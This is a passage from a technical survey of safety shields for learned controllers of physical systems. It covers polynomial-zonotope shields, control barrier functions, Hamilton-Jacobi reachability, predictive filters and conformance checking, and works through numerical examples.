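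Kochdumper and colleagues print the solution (0.04, 0.2) instead. It doesn't satisfy their own constraint, because the left side is −0.244 and the limit is −0.3. Their answer does fit an uncertainty of 0.01 in x₁, which is the bound on the noise in this example. The term 0.1β in their reachable set may therefore be a misprint for 0.01β. Recomputing the problem with the exact solution and a noise of 0.01 gives (0.034, 0.172):

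| Uncertainty in x₁ | Corrected a and b | Inputs u₁ and u₂ | True x₁ + 4x₂ without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.012 and 0.189 | −0.494 and 1.189 | 7.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 and 0.172 | −0.483 and 1.172 | 7.99 |

Both corrections are safe, but the linear safety layer's correction of the same action ended at 8.015. With the smaller uncertainty, the shield certifies about 49.6% of the square, nearly all the safe actions.

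The distance in these calculations is between factors, not inputs. A change of 1 in a factor always corresponds to half the range of its input, so the shield treats a change of 0.5 in u₁ as equal to a change of 1 in u₂. Measuring the distance between inputs instead would give a different action, with a = −0.04 and b = 0.06. A designer who cares more about one input than another has to add weights.

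#### How reliable the search is

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (2020), which Kochdumper and colleagues describe as the closest earlier method, looks for a safe action by random sampling. This can fail when few actions are safe. If safe actions make up 1% of the range, 100 random samples contain none of them 37% of the time.

Kochdumper and colleagues say that mixed-integer optimisation always finds the smallest correction. This requires a solver that can find the global optimum of a non-convex problem. For the full polynomial version they use BONMIN, whose algorithms guarantee a global optimum only for convex problems. A suboptimal answer is still safe if it satisfies the constraints, but the correction may be larger than necessary.

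Two corrections may also be equally good. A car aimed at the middle of a box could turn either way, and a tiny change in its measured position might change which way it turns. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, avoid this problem by assuming that the set of safe actions is convex, which makes the closest safe action unique. They call this a mild assumption because designers commonly use convex sets that fit inside the true safe region.

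Even when the closest safe action is unique, many unsafe actions can share it. For example, (0.3, 0) and (0.167, 0.086) are both corrected to (0.034, 0.172). Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. During training, both unsafe actions receive the same reward, although the second is much closer to being safe. A common remedy is to reduce the reward by a penalty that grows with the distance between the unsafe action and the corrected one.

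### The faster linear version

When the polynomial problem takes too long to solve, the shield can enclose each reachable set in an ordinary zonotope using Kochdumper and Althoff's rule, which treats every product of factors as an independent uncertainty. This makes the constraints linear in the action. If the shield also measures distance as the sum of the changes in the factors, the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program, which is much faster to solve.

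In the two-input example, this leads back to the constraint of the sound linear model, with 0.01 added for noise:

2.35a − 1.75b ≤ −2.21

Replacing the polynomial by a zonotope therefore gives up everything that the nonlinear reachable set gained in this example.

Kochdumper and colleagues recover part of the gain by first testing the proposed action against the original polynomial inequalities. The action a = 0, b = 0.5 passes this test and is left unchanged, even though it violates the linear constraint. The linear constraint is needed only for actions that fail the test.

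The corrections to those actions can be much larger. The proposal (0.3, 0) moves to (−0.94, 0), a total change of 1.24 in the factors, compared with 0.44 for the polynomial solution. The correction also jumps at the boundary. The action (0.034, 0.172) passes unchanged, but one just beyond it moves by about 0.85. In a narrow space, the linear program may have no solution even though a safe action exists.

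The corrected action is still safe, because every solution of the linear problem also satisfies the polynomial constraints. For the racecar, Kochdumper and colleagues use a quadratic program built similarly.

### Plans that change over time

A car that has to move around a box and then straighten out needs at least two steering commands, so a plan with a single constant action isn't enough.

#### Several constant actions

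The shield can divide the horizon into segments, each with its own constant action. It computes the reachable set for the first segment, then starts the next segment from the set at the end of the first and adds new action factors. With two segments and two inputs, the racecar's plan has four factors. The polynomials contain products of factors from different segments, which describe how an early turn changes the effect of a later command.

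The learned controller has to propose actions in the same form. Frequent replanning lets the car react to changes and makes it less likely to end up in a dead end.

Kochdumper and colleagues also allow the input to vary smoothly as a polynomial in time, such as c₁ + c₂t + c₃t². The coefficients replace the constant action, and an extra constraint keeps the input within its limits throughout. In the two-input example, a plan with two constant segments reached more states than a quadratic one, so it had a better chance of avoiding an obstacle. But a smooth plan avoids sudden changes of input, which can be uncomfortable for passengers or wear out the machine.

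#### Feedback during the plan

As in the robust planners described earlier, feedback can keep disturbances from widening the reachable set too much. The input is then

u = u_ref + K(x − x_ref)

where u_ref is the planned input, x_ref is the trajectory that it would produce without disturbances, and K is a fixed matrix that determines how strongly the controller corrects deviations. In the system x' = u + w, for example, a disturbance of up to 0.1 can move the state by 1 in ten seconds. With K = −1, the deviation never exceeds 0.1.

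The shield computes the reachable set for x, u_ref and x_ref together and then chooses u_ref. The published equation also includes the disturbance in the line for x_ref. The disturbance should not be in that line, because if the real and planned trajectories started from the same state and had the same disturbance, they would be identical and the feedback would do nothing.

Feedback uses part of the input range. In the small example, it can change the input by up to 0.1 in either direction, so the planned input has to stay at least 0.1 from its limits. Kochdumper and colleagues add a constraint to ensure this.

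They compute K for their traffic tests from a linearised model of the car. The guarantee still holds, because the reachable set uses the nonlinear dynamics with whatever K the designer has chosen. A poor K makes the set wider and the shield more conservative.

### The shape of the robot

To keep the whole body of the car clear of obstacles, Kochdumper and colleagues replace the reachable set with the occupancy set, which contains every point that any part of the car could occupy. A point of the car that lies d₁ ahead of the centre and d₂ to its left has the coordinates

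s_x + d₁ cos ψ − d₂ sin ψ,  s_y + d₁ sin ψ + d₂ cos ψ

The shield encloses the sine and cosine in polynomials with an error bound, so the result is again a polynomial zonotope. The constraints must hold for every d₁ and d₂ within the car's outline.

The simplest approach treats d₁ and d₂ as further uncertainties, like measurement errors. This is often too conservative, because the body is much larger than the errors and its reach depends on the heading, which the action controls. If the racecar faces a wall and drives straight, its front is 25.5 cm ahead of its centre. At a heading of about 31 degrees, a corner reaches 29.8 cm towards the wall. A shield that ignores how the action affects the heading has to allow at least 29.8 cm for every action. This lowers the speed limit for driving straight from about 0.47 to 0.45 metres per second.

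The better approach keeps this connection and removes d₁ and d₂ from the inequalities exactly, using Fourier–Motzkin elimination. A constraint that is linear in the unwanted variable δ requires p(α) + q(α)δ to stay below a limit for every δ between −1 and 1. Checking δ = −1 and δ = 1 is enough, which gives one inequality for p − q and one for p + q. For a rectangular car and a flat wall, this means checking the four corners. The method can't handle higher powers of the unwanted variable, so the shield first encloses those terms in a zonotope.

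### Reducing the computation

Short time steps produce many nearly identical constraints, because a car that approaches a box may touch it in dozens of consecutive intervals. Constraint grouping replaces similar inequalities with a single one. Kochdumper and colleagues give the example

1.1a + 0.7ab ≤ 0.3
1.3a + 0.5ab ≤ 0.3

Each coefficient differs from its average by 0.1. For a and b between −1 and 1, these differences can add at most 0.2 to the left side, so the single constraint

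1.2a + 0.6ab ≤ 0.1

guarantees both. At b = 0, however, the original constraints allow a up to 0.23, and the grouped constraint only up to 0.083.

Grouping also reduces the number of 0-or-1 choices, but the plan then has to use the same side of the obstacle for every interval in a group, even if using different sides would be safe.

Another option is to replace a non-convex safe region with the largest convex region that fits inside, which removes the choices. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar by placing a zonotope inside the safe set and making its generators as long as possible. Its objective favours round zonotopes, so the zonotope can leave out much of a long, narrow safe set. Any convex replacement may also remove one of the two routes for a car with room on both sides of a box.

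#### Sets computed in advance

If the shield uses precomputed reachable sets, substituting the measured state into the inequalities leaves only the action's factors. The traffic tests used 60 such sets, and a quadrotor flying in three dimensions needed only one.

Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, consider the general-purpose sets too inefficient for road traffic, and say this is why, in that application, the earlier shield protected the car only after training. Their method computes the reachable sets while the car is driving. To make this fast enough, it uses a linear model with separate accelerations along and across the road. The model must include every movement of the real car, so the nonlinearity becomes part of the model error that recorded data has to cover.

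### The time the shield needs

The racecar's optimisation takes 0.14 seconds on average, and the car can travel 7 cm in that time.

Kochdumper and colleagues describe a standard way to account for this. The designer allots a fixed time to the computation. The shield predicts all the states the car could be in at the end of this time under its current plan, and uses them as the starting set for the new plan. If the computation finishes early, the car waits until the allotted time is over to switch plans. If it takes too long, the car continues with its previous safe plan or performs a fail-safe manoeuvre.

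Allotting more time makes the computation more likely to finish before its deadline, but it also makes the starting set larger and the reaction slower.

### What happens after the horizon

The theorem covers only the time up to the horizon. If the shield can't find a new plan at the next decision, the car can still follow the rest of the old one. In the traffic tests, the horizon is 0.8 seconds and the car replans after 0.4 seconds, so 0.4 seconds of the old plan remain, after which the basic shield gives no guarantee.

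A short horizon can also hide an unavoidable collision. A car driving at 20 m/s covers 16 m in 0.8 s, but needs 25 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². An obstacle 20 m ahead therefore doesn't affect a 0.8 s plan, although braking can no longer prevent the collision.

If nothing else moves, ending every plan at a safe standstill solves this problem, because the machine can stay there indefinitely. Kochdumper and colleagues' test with the three-dimensional quadrotor works this way: each 3-second plan accelerates to a chosen speed and then slows to zero. More accurate reachable sets don't solve the problem, because the missing information is about what happens after the last set.

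That test takes its simplified motion model from RTS. In this model, position depends linearly on the chosen speed. A separate controller makes the real quadrotor follow the planned path. The nonlinear effects then appear in the difference between the planned and actual paths, so a guarantee for the real quadrotor needs a bound on this difference.

A separate fail-safe planner can also take over when the shield finds no solution. The planner must still have a safe fallback then, so the shield has to ensure there will be one before it approves a new plan.

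In traffic, a stopped car may not be safe. Wang and Althoff use invariably safe sets, which contain the states from which a car can avoid collisions for all future time. They approximate these sets from the inside with polytopes. Each intended trajectory must have a fail-safe trajectory that leads from it into such a set.

This guarantees safety without a time limit, provided that the car's model covers the real vehicle and other road users behave as predicted. The car starts with a verified fail-safe trajectory and accepts a new plan only if that plan also has one. If the shield can't verify a new plan in time, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has, which ends in a state where it can remain safe.

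## Barrier functions, value functions and predictive filters

The shield of Kochdumper and colleagues needs reachable sets that cover every allowed action at once. Other shields don't need these sets. Those based on barrier functions limit the state's current rate of change, those based on value functions look up a stored measure of danger, and predictive filters search for a single safe continuation. Each handles the nonlinear effect of an action differently, so they fail in different situations.

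### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. The filter keeps the state in this set by limiting how fast h may fall. For control-affine dynamics, x' = f₀(x) + G(x)u, the condition on the action is

∇h(x)·(f₀(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ∇h contains the slopes of h with respect to the state variables, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 10h. As a result, h can fall quickly deep inside the safe set but cannot fall at the boundary.

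Once the current state is known, everything in this condition except u is a known number, so the condition is a linear inequality in the action. There is no linearisation error, however strongly f₀, G and h curve. The closest allowed action is the solution of a quadratic program. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a closed formula for the case of one constraint. The formula has the same form as the correction in the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, but its slopes come from the dynamics at the current state rather than from a fit to random actions.

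Finding h is the difficult part, because every state in the safe set needs at least one action that satisfies the condition. The distance to an obstacle is often a poor choice for h. For a wheeled robot, the rate of change of this distance depends on the speed but not the rate of turn, so the filter could brake but not steer.

If the actions are accelerations, the rate of change of the distance contains no action, so engineers differentiate again. For a car at distance d from a wall, with speed v and acceleration a, they replace h = d with h₁ = α₁d − v. The rate of change of h₁ is −α₁v − a, which contains the action.

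Limits on the action are also a problem, because the standard definition of a CBF allows actions of any size. With α₁ = 1 per second, a car at 20 m/s that reaches h₁ = 0 would have to brake at 20 m/s². If it can brake at only 8 m/s², the designer has to lower α₁ to 0.4 per second, and the filter then starts braking 50 m from the wall instead of 20 m.

#### Holding the action between samples

The proof that h stays positive requires the condition to hold at every instant, but a computer updates the action only at intervals. If states above x = 2 are unsafe in the earlier system x' = xu, we can use h = 2 − x. With α(h) = 10h, the condition is xu ≤ 10(2 − x). If a controller adjusted u continuously to satisfy this condition, x could never cross 2.

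If the controller updates u every 0.1 seconds and x is 1.9, the condition allows u up to 0.526. Holding that value for the whole interval takes x to 2.003. The true limit on u is 0.513. The condition is exact at the start of the interval, but the effect of u then grows as x grows.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, correct the condition for this. With their signs adapted to the convention used here, it becomes

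∇h(x)·(f₀(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −(γ/T)h(x) + ½Tη

where T is the interval, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and η is an upper bound on how quickly the rate of change of h can worsen during the interval. The new term is the second-order remainder from Taylor's theorem, applied to time. Inserting the condition into Taylor's formula shows that h stays non-negative throughout the interval and not just at its end.

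If u lies between −1 and 1 in the example, η is about 2.1 and the limit on u falls from 0.526 to 0.471. The new limit is safe and only slightly too strict, and the condition remains linear in the action.

How η is bounded matters a great deal. Breeden and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot driving round an obstacle, with an interval of 0.1 seconds. An older correction, built from the steepest slopes anywhere in the safe set, tightened the condition by about 10⁵⁰, which rules out every action, while theirs tightened it by 0.13. With their correction, the strip along the boundary that the robot may be unable to use narrows with the square of the interval, from 0.013 at 0.1 seconds to 0.00013 at 0.01 seconds. With the older correction and its direct improvements, the width falls roughly in proportion to the interval at best. In a test with a corridor 0.3 units wide, the robot got through with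 the new correction but stopped with the best of the alternatives.

Computing a tight η requires the set of states reachable within one interval, or an enclosure of that set. This again calls for reachability analysis, but over a tenth of a second instead of several seconds. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) also computes its margin from an enclosure, and in its example the margin grew by about 9% when the interval became ten times as long. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds the same kind of error for groups of agents, some of which may be hostile.

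A designer can also leave the condition unchanged and accept a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the error from holding the action is small enough, the state stays within a slightly larger set. The designer can then choose a safe set with some room around it.

#### States where the filter switches off

Short intervals don't solve every problem. Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations*, tested a filter on a 33-gram quadrotor that moved only up and down. Its model was linear, but its safe set was an ellipse in height z and vertical speed v:

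h = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4v²

Every term in the rate of change of h contains v as a factor. When v is zero, that rate is zero whatever the thrust, so the filter passes any action. But the thrust still accelerates the quadrotor during the next interval, and h then starts to fall.

The controller commanded 5% less thrust than the quadrotor needed to hover. Near v = 0, the filter switched rapidly between correcting this command and passing it unchanged, and the quadrotor left the safe set. The same happened in a simulation of a similar system with one-millisecond steps.

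Brunke and colleagues tried three remedies. They blended in a known safe action wherever the thrust had little influence on h, rotated the ellipse by 30 degrees, and replaced it with a flat-sided set. All three kept the quadrotor inside the protected set, except that it briefly left the flat-sided set while remaining inside the original ellipse. The flat-sided set also excluded a large part of the ellipse. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) instead combines several barrier functions, so that another is active where one is not, and derives a maximum sampling interval.

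#### Discrete time and other dynamics

A discrete-time CBF limits the value of h at the next sample:

h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

This includes the full effect of holding the action, so the condition is no longer linear in the action. For x' = xu, the next state is x·exp(uT), and the condition with γ = 1 gives the exact limit of 0.513. In general, the filter has to solve a nonlinear program, even if the continuous dynamics are control-affine. The condition also doesn't constrain the state between samples. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) adds a margin to cover those intervals, and its method also works for constraints that depend on the action.

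*CBF-RL* (2025) returns to the linear condition to make reinforcement learning faster, on the grounds that simulators typically use steps of 0.01 seconds or less. This is usually reasonable, but a short step doesn't guarantee that the linear condition will work. It failed with a step of 0.01 seconds in the *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm* experiment described earlier.

If the dynamics aren't control-affine, the barrier condition is no longer linear in the action, even at a single instant. For example, when a controller sets both a car's speed and the angle of its front wheels, the condition may multiply one action by a function of the other. The designer can restore the control-affine form by making the rates of change of these two commands the new actions, but the original commands then become part of the state, and h has to be differentiated once more.

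A CBF filter can work perfectly and still leave the system stuck. Mestres and colleagues study filters that act continuously and find that the system may come to rest at the edge of the obstacle, circle forever or drift away without limit. For systems with two state variables and a bounded obstacle, they prove that the number of unwanted resting points is odd, so there is always at least one. Sometimes this point is unstable and almost every trajectory moves past it, but in other cases it attracts nearby trajectories. Choosing a different h for the same safe set doesn't remove an attracting point.

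### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability replaces the hand-designed h with a function computed from the dynamics. Let d(x) be the signed distance to the unsafe set, negative inside it. The value V(x, τ) is the smallest signed distance over the next τ seconds when the controller maximizes that minimum and the disturbance minimizes it. If V is zero or less, the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set.

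The car from the previous section drives at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 20 m ahead and can brake at 8 m/s². Over a horizon τ of 0.8 seconds, full braking keeps it at least 6.6 m from the obstacle, so V is positive. Over 2.5 seconds or more, V is −5 m, because the car needs 25 m to stop. With a long enough τ, the value function identifies the collisions that a short-horizon shield misses.

The value function starts from V(x, 0) = d(x) and satisfies

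max{ ∂V/∂τ − max_u min_w ∇V·f(x, u, w), V − d(x) } = 0

The first entry describes how V changes under the best action and the worst disturbance. The second keeps V from exceeding the current distance. The equation uses the full dynamics f, which need not be control-affine, without linearising them around a reference trajectory.

The filter lets the learned controller act as long as V is positive. When V reaches zero, it applies the action that maximises the worst-case rate of change of V. If the horizon is long enough to cover all future danger, this is the ideal filter that Hsu and colleagues describe, which intervenes only when necessary. In practice the filter must switch slightly earlier, because V can fall while the computer holds an action.

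#### The cost of a grid

The classical method stores V at the points of a grid. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) considers a pursuit between two aircraft, which has three state variables in relative coordinates, and uses 81 points for each state variable, or 531,441 in total. At the same resolution, six state variables would need about 280 billion points, and the 13 of a full quadrotor model would need about 6 × 10²⁴.

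Some systems can be split into smaller parts. The same pursuit written in absolute coordinates has six variables, but only the relative positions and headings matter, so the three-dimensional solution still applies. A general quadrotor can't be simplified like this.

#### Neural approximations

A neural network can represent V without a grid. DeepReach (2021) trains one to satisfy the equation at randomly sampled states. Its training penalises errors in both directions equally, although only overestimating V is dangerous, because the filter may then treat an unsafe state as safe.

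Givens and colleagues change the training so that errors fall on the safe side. Their network can't produce a value above d(x), and they train it to keep the first entry of the equation below −ε instead of at zero. They prove that an exact solution of this modified problem never exceeds the true V and is at most ετ below it. On the six-variable pursuit, DeepReach classified 1.2% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 0.06% for the new method.

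The aircraft still collided in 2.1% of runs against a simple pursuer and 7.8% against a stronger one, even from starting states known to be safe. This is possibly because the filter takes its evasive action from the slope of V, which can be inaccurate even where V has the correct sign. For the 13-variable quadrotor, the filter reduced collisions from 8.5% to 5.2%, but nobody had verified that those starting states were safe.

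Other networks handle many more variables. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, replace the differential equation with a rule that works backwards through time steps:

V(x, k) = min( d(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w), k + 1) )

The largest test, with 80 state variables, involves determining from which states a network of components can reach a target. The system has a special structure that allows the results to be compared with an exact solution. The method misclassified about 2.1% of the states that cannot reach the target as able to reach it. This result is stronger evidence that the method scales than that it would be reliable on an 80-variable robot.

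Their racing test is closer to practice. The network received an image of over 16,000 pixels showing the track around a simulated car. In trials on both familiar and new tracks, the filtered controller had no collisions at average speeds above 9 m/s, while the unfiltered one crashed in about half the trials. A physical model car then completed ten laps with the filter and had no collisions, compared with three collisions in the first lap without it.

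To find the best action, Feng and colleagues try only the extreme values of each control. This is correct for control-affine dynamics in continuous time, where the rate of change of V is linear in the action. But when the action is held constant for a whole time step, V at the end of the step is a nonlinear function of the action, and its maximum can lie between the extremes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore doesn't converge to the exact solution of the discrete-time problem.

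#### What guarantee remains

The theorem of Givens and colleagues applies to an exact solution, but a trained network only approximates one. They convert the network's largest error into a safety margin, but they estimate that error from 200,000 samples. The resulting bound holds, with 99.9% confidence, for 99% of states drawn at random. The system may still reach a state where the bound fails, and a controller that pushes towards the boundary doesn't visit states at random, so the 99% figure may not apply to the states it visits.

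Feng and colleagues certify a region in a similar way, allowing at most 1% of its states to lead to a violation. For a 13-variable quadrotor that must fly through a gate, the certified region covered 3.65% of the state space. Most other states were unrecoverable because the quadrotor was already falling too fast. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) derives probabilistic guarantees for learned value functions and their policies, and tests filters that combine several networks.

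Guaranteeing safety in every state requires formally verifying the network. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) encodes the network in a mixed-integer program to verify it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) includes verification in the training pipeline and notes that local searches for counterexamples can cover only a small part of the failures in a system with many variables.

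### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a function that covers all states. At every step, it looks for one plan that starts with an action close to the proposed one and ends somewhere safe:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖
subject to x₀ = current state, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), every uᵢ allowed, every xᵢ safe, and x_N in the terminal set

The filter applies u₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. If the model is exact, a safe plan always exists at that step, because the filter can follow the rest of the old plan and then switch to the controller that keeps the system safe in the terminal set.

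The plan uses the nonlinear dynamics, so an exact solution contains no linearisation error, but solvers don't find one immediately. Sequential quadratic programming, a common method, repeatedly linearises the problem around its current guess and solves the resulting quadratic program.

The system x' = xu shows what can go wrong. Suppose x starts at 1, must not exceed 2 after one second, and the controller proposes u = 1. The exact limit is 0.693. A solver that starts from u = 0 produces the following:

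| Iteration | Action u | Predicted x | True x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2 | 2.718 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 2 | 2.087 |
| 3 | 0.694 | 2 | 2.002 |

Although each linearised problem is solved exactly, each solution is unsafe because the exponential curve always lies above its tangent. More iterations make the violation tiny, but a controller with a deadline may have to stop after one or two. As a precaution that takes little computation, the controller can simulate the final plan with the nonlinear model and keep following the previous plan if the new one fails.

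Local minima cause a different failure. If the solver's first guess passes an obstacle on the left, small improvements to that guess won't lead to a plan that passes on the right. The solver may then return a larger correction than necessary, or fail to find a plan when one exists. This makes the filter more conservative but not unsafe, as long as the old plan is still available.

#### Disturbances

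The plan above assumes no disturbances. To handle them, the filter needs the tubes and tightened constraints of the robust planners described earlier, which add computation and make the filter more conservative.

Didier and Zeilinger (2024) point out in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* that, in practice, unmodelled dynamics and sensor noise often leave the optimization problem without a solution. Engineers then let the plan violate the state constraints at a penalty, but this generally gives up the theoretical guarantee once a violation occurs. An earlier method restores part of the guarantee by solving two problems at each step. The first finds the smallest violation that makes a plan possible, and the second finds the action closest to the proposed one that is compatible with that violation. Without disturbances, the state then returns to the safe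 set.

Didier and Zeilinger train an approximation of the first problem's solution, which serves as a discrete-time barrier function. Their filter needs to predict only one step ahead and can approve a safe action with a single evaluation, but it still has to solve a nonlinear program to correct an unsafe one. They prove that, roughly, the system's distance from the safe set stays limited in proportion to the size of the disturbances and approximation errors. This guarantees recovery, which is weaker than guaranteeing that the system never leaves the safe set.

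### Model predictive shielding

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, avoids optimisation altogether. The shield has a backup policy, such as braking to a stop, and does the following at each step:

1. Simulate one step of the learned controller's action.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the backup policy reaches a safe resting state without passing through an unsafe one, apply the learned controller's action. Otherwise, apply the backup policy's action.

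Safety follows by induction. If the backup policy can rescue the system from the current state, it can also do so after the next step, because the shield has either just checked this or is already using that policy. The computation grows linearly with N, and simulating one trajectory of a nonlinear system is easy.

The backup policy can be a neural network. If it is bad, the shield intervenes more often but remains safe. For example, a backup policy that only brakes makes the shield reject every action that brings a car within its braking distance of an obstacle, even if the car could easily steer around it.

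The proof assumes known, deterministic dynamics. One simulated trajectory doesn't cover a range of disturbances, and testing a few random ones gives only statistical evidence. Bastani also notes that some resting states are unstable. A pole balanced on a cart is at rest when upright, but the slightest push topples it, so the backup policy needs feedback that stabilises a region around that state.

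### A simple plan and a bound on the tracking error

*Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)*, by Shao and colleagues, separates planning from control. The learned controller chooses a few parameters of a simple trajectory, such as the speed to reach, and a conventional tracking controller makes the robot follow it. Every trajectory ends with the robot stopped.

Before the robot runs, Shao and colleagues compute two collections of zonotopes. One contains the positions along all the simple trajectories. The other contains the tracking error (the difference between the planned and real positions) and the robot's body. Adding the two gives a set that contains the real robot, and fixing the trajectory parameters leaves the part for one plan.

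During operation, the shield tests the proposed plan against the obstacles. If the plan fails, the shield samples other parameters, sorts them by distance from the proposal, and takes the first safe one. If it finds none, the robot continues its previous plan and, if necessary, follows it to a stop. In simulation, the shield took 0.06 seconds on average for a car and 0.22 seconds for a drone with 12 state variables, well within their planning intervals of two seconds and one second.

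The bound on the tracking error is the weak point. Standard reachability tools gave bounds that were far too large, so Shao and colleagues simulate the robot at the corners of each box of starting states and parameters and enclose the errors they observe. They justify this with a proof for a simple linear model of one actuator, in which the error is proportional to the commanded change and so is largest at the ends of the range. A nonlinear robot may behave differently. For example, if the error varied as k(1 − k) for a parameter k between 0 and 1, it would be zero at both ends and largest in the middle.

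Their safety theorem accordingly begins by supposing that the error set is large enough. The number of corners also doubles with every additional variable.

The table compares the methods in this section:

| Method | What it assumes | What it computes online | Where nonlinearity can still cause error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Control-affine dynamics and a valid h | A quadratic program | The action's effect changes while the computer holds it |
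| HJ reachability on a grid | A full model with few state variables | A lookup of V and its slope | Coarse grid, held actions |
| Neural HJ reachability | A model or simulator | Evaluations of a network | Wrong values or slopes of V |
| Predictive safety filter | A model and a terminal set | A nonlinear program | Unfinished solver iterations, disturbances outside the margins |
| Model predictive shielding | An exact, deterministic model and a backup policy | One simulated trajectory | Disturbances, motion between time steps |
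| RTS | A tracking controller and a valid error bound | Tests of sampled plans | Tracking errors larger than those at the corners |

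## When the model itself is learned or wrong

A shield can enclose every trajectory of its model and still fail to enclose the real machine's trajectory. In the earlier model x' = xu, suppose x starts at 1 and must stay below 2 for one second. The exact limit on a constant action is then u = ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the real actuator is 10% stronger than the model assumes, the system follows x' = 1.1xu, and this action takes x to 2.14. Polynomial zonotopes or shorter time steps wouldn't help, because the limit is already exact for the model.

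The gap between the real dynamics and a linear prediction has two parts:

f_real − f_linear = (f_real − f_model) + (f_model − f_linear)

The methods described earlier can bound the linearisation error, f_model − f_linear, using only the model. The model error, f_real − f_model, has to be estimated from data. The shield by Kochdumper and colleagues guarantees safety despite process noise and measurement errors, but only while both stay within the ranges assumed in its design.

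### Conformance checking

Engineers usually cover the model error by adding a disturbance to the model and choosing its range from recordings of the machine. Conformance checking tests whether that range is wide enough. The model's reachable set must contain the measured value at every time step of every recording. If it doesn't, the engineers widen the range and check again.

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this property, reachset conformance, as necessary and sufficient for transferring safety results from a model to the real system. It is sufficient because the reachable sets of a conformant model enclose those of the real system. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) relies on this sufficiency.

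Trace conformance is stricter than reachset conformance because it requires a single sequence of disturbances to reproduce the whole recording. Suppose a robot's measured position differs from the prediction by 2 cm after one step, 1 cm after two and 5 cm after three. A disturbance of up to 2 cm per step allows deviations of up to 2, 4 and 6 cm, so the model is reachset-conformant. But the deviation grew by 4 cm during the third step alone, so trace conformance requires allowing disturbances of up to 4 cm per step. Simulation conformance also requires the model to reproduce the measured internal states.

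This matters for a shield that replans, because a new prediction started after the second step would have allowed for a drift of at most 2 cm. The recordings should therefore be cut into pieces that start wherever the shield may replan.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) uses a linear program to compute the smallest ranges for all three versions. Each source of uncertainty, such as motor torque or sensor noise, has an unknown width. The program finds the widths that minimise the size of the resulting reachable sets, while requiring that disturbances within these widths can explain every recorded deviation.

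The program works with a linearised model, so its answer may not hold for the nonlinear one. Lützow and colleagues bound this linearisation error with Taylor's formula and widen the nonlinear model's uncertainty enough to cancel it. They tested this on a simulated quadrotor that was 5% heavier than its model, with disturbances of increasing size. Without the correction, the share of new trajectories that satisfied simulation conformance fell from about 90% to 70% as the disturbances grew. With it, the share was about 96%, and the reachable sets were 7% to 30% larger.

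The correction also has limits. On data from an industrial robot, the error bound for the simulation-conformant models grew without limit over several steps because the friction in the robot's joints changes abruptly near zero speed.

### What the recordings leave open

A model that conforms with every recording may still not conform with behavior that wasn't recorded. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* states that a finite number of samples can't prove conformance in general.

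Lützow and colleagues show that if later runs come from the same distribution as the recordings, the model covers, on average, at least a share 1 − d/(n + 1) of new trajectories, where n is the number of recordings and d the number of unknown widths. For a pendulum with five widths and 500 recordings, this bound is 99.0%. The share is also at least 95% with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising that 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 recordings.

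These figures are less reassuring for a shield that runs all day. The pendulum trajectories in the experiments last half a second, so an hour contains 7,200 of them. Coverage of 95% would leave up to 360 of these uncovered. Most of those would probably be harmless, since a collision also requires an obstacle in the pendulum's path.

The condition on the distribution is harder to meet. A controller that is still learning changes its actions from week to week, and the recordings come from an earlier version. Suppose engineers record the system x' = 1.1xu only under actions up to 0.2 in size. The model x' = xu can then reproduce every recording if it includes a disturbance of ±0.025. Using this model, the shield predicts that u = 0.67 takes x to at most 1.99 and approves the action, but the real system reaches 2.09.

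An assumed disturbance range can fail even when the conditions are kept the same. In a maritime case study, *Staying on Spec* (2026) drew the control inputs from the same distribution as in the earlier reachability computation, then compared the measured disturbances with the assumed range. In two of the 60 trials in waves, the disturbances fell outside that range. The vessel may still have stayed within its reachable sets, because they allow for the worst combination of disturbances.

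Data can also shrink an overly cautious range. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) starts from a wide disturbance set and rules out past disturbances that could not have produced the recorded data. It uses the remaining ones to build a smaller set that contains future disturbances with high probability.

### Predictive filters for neural network models

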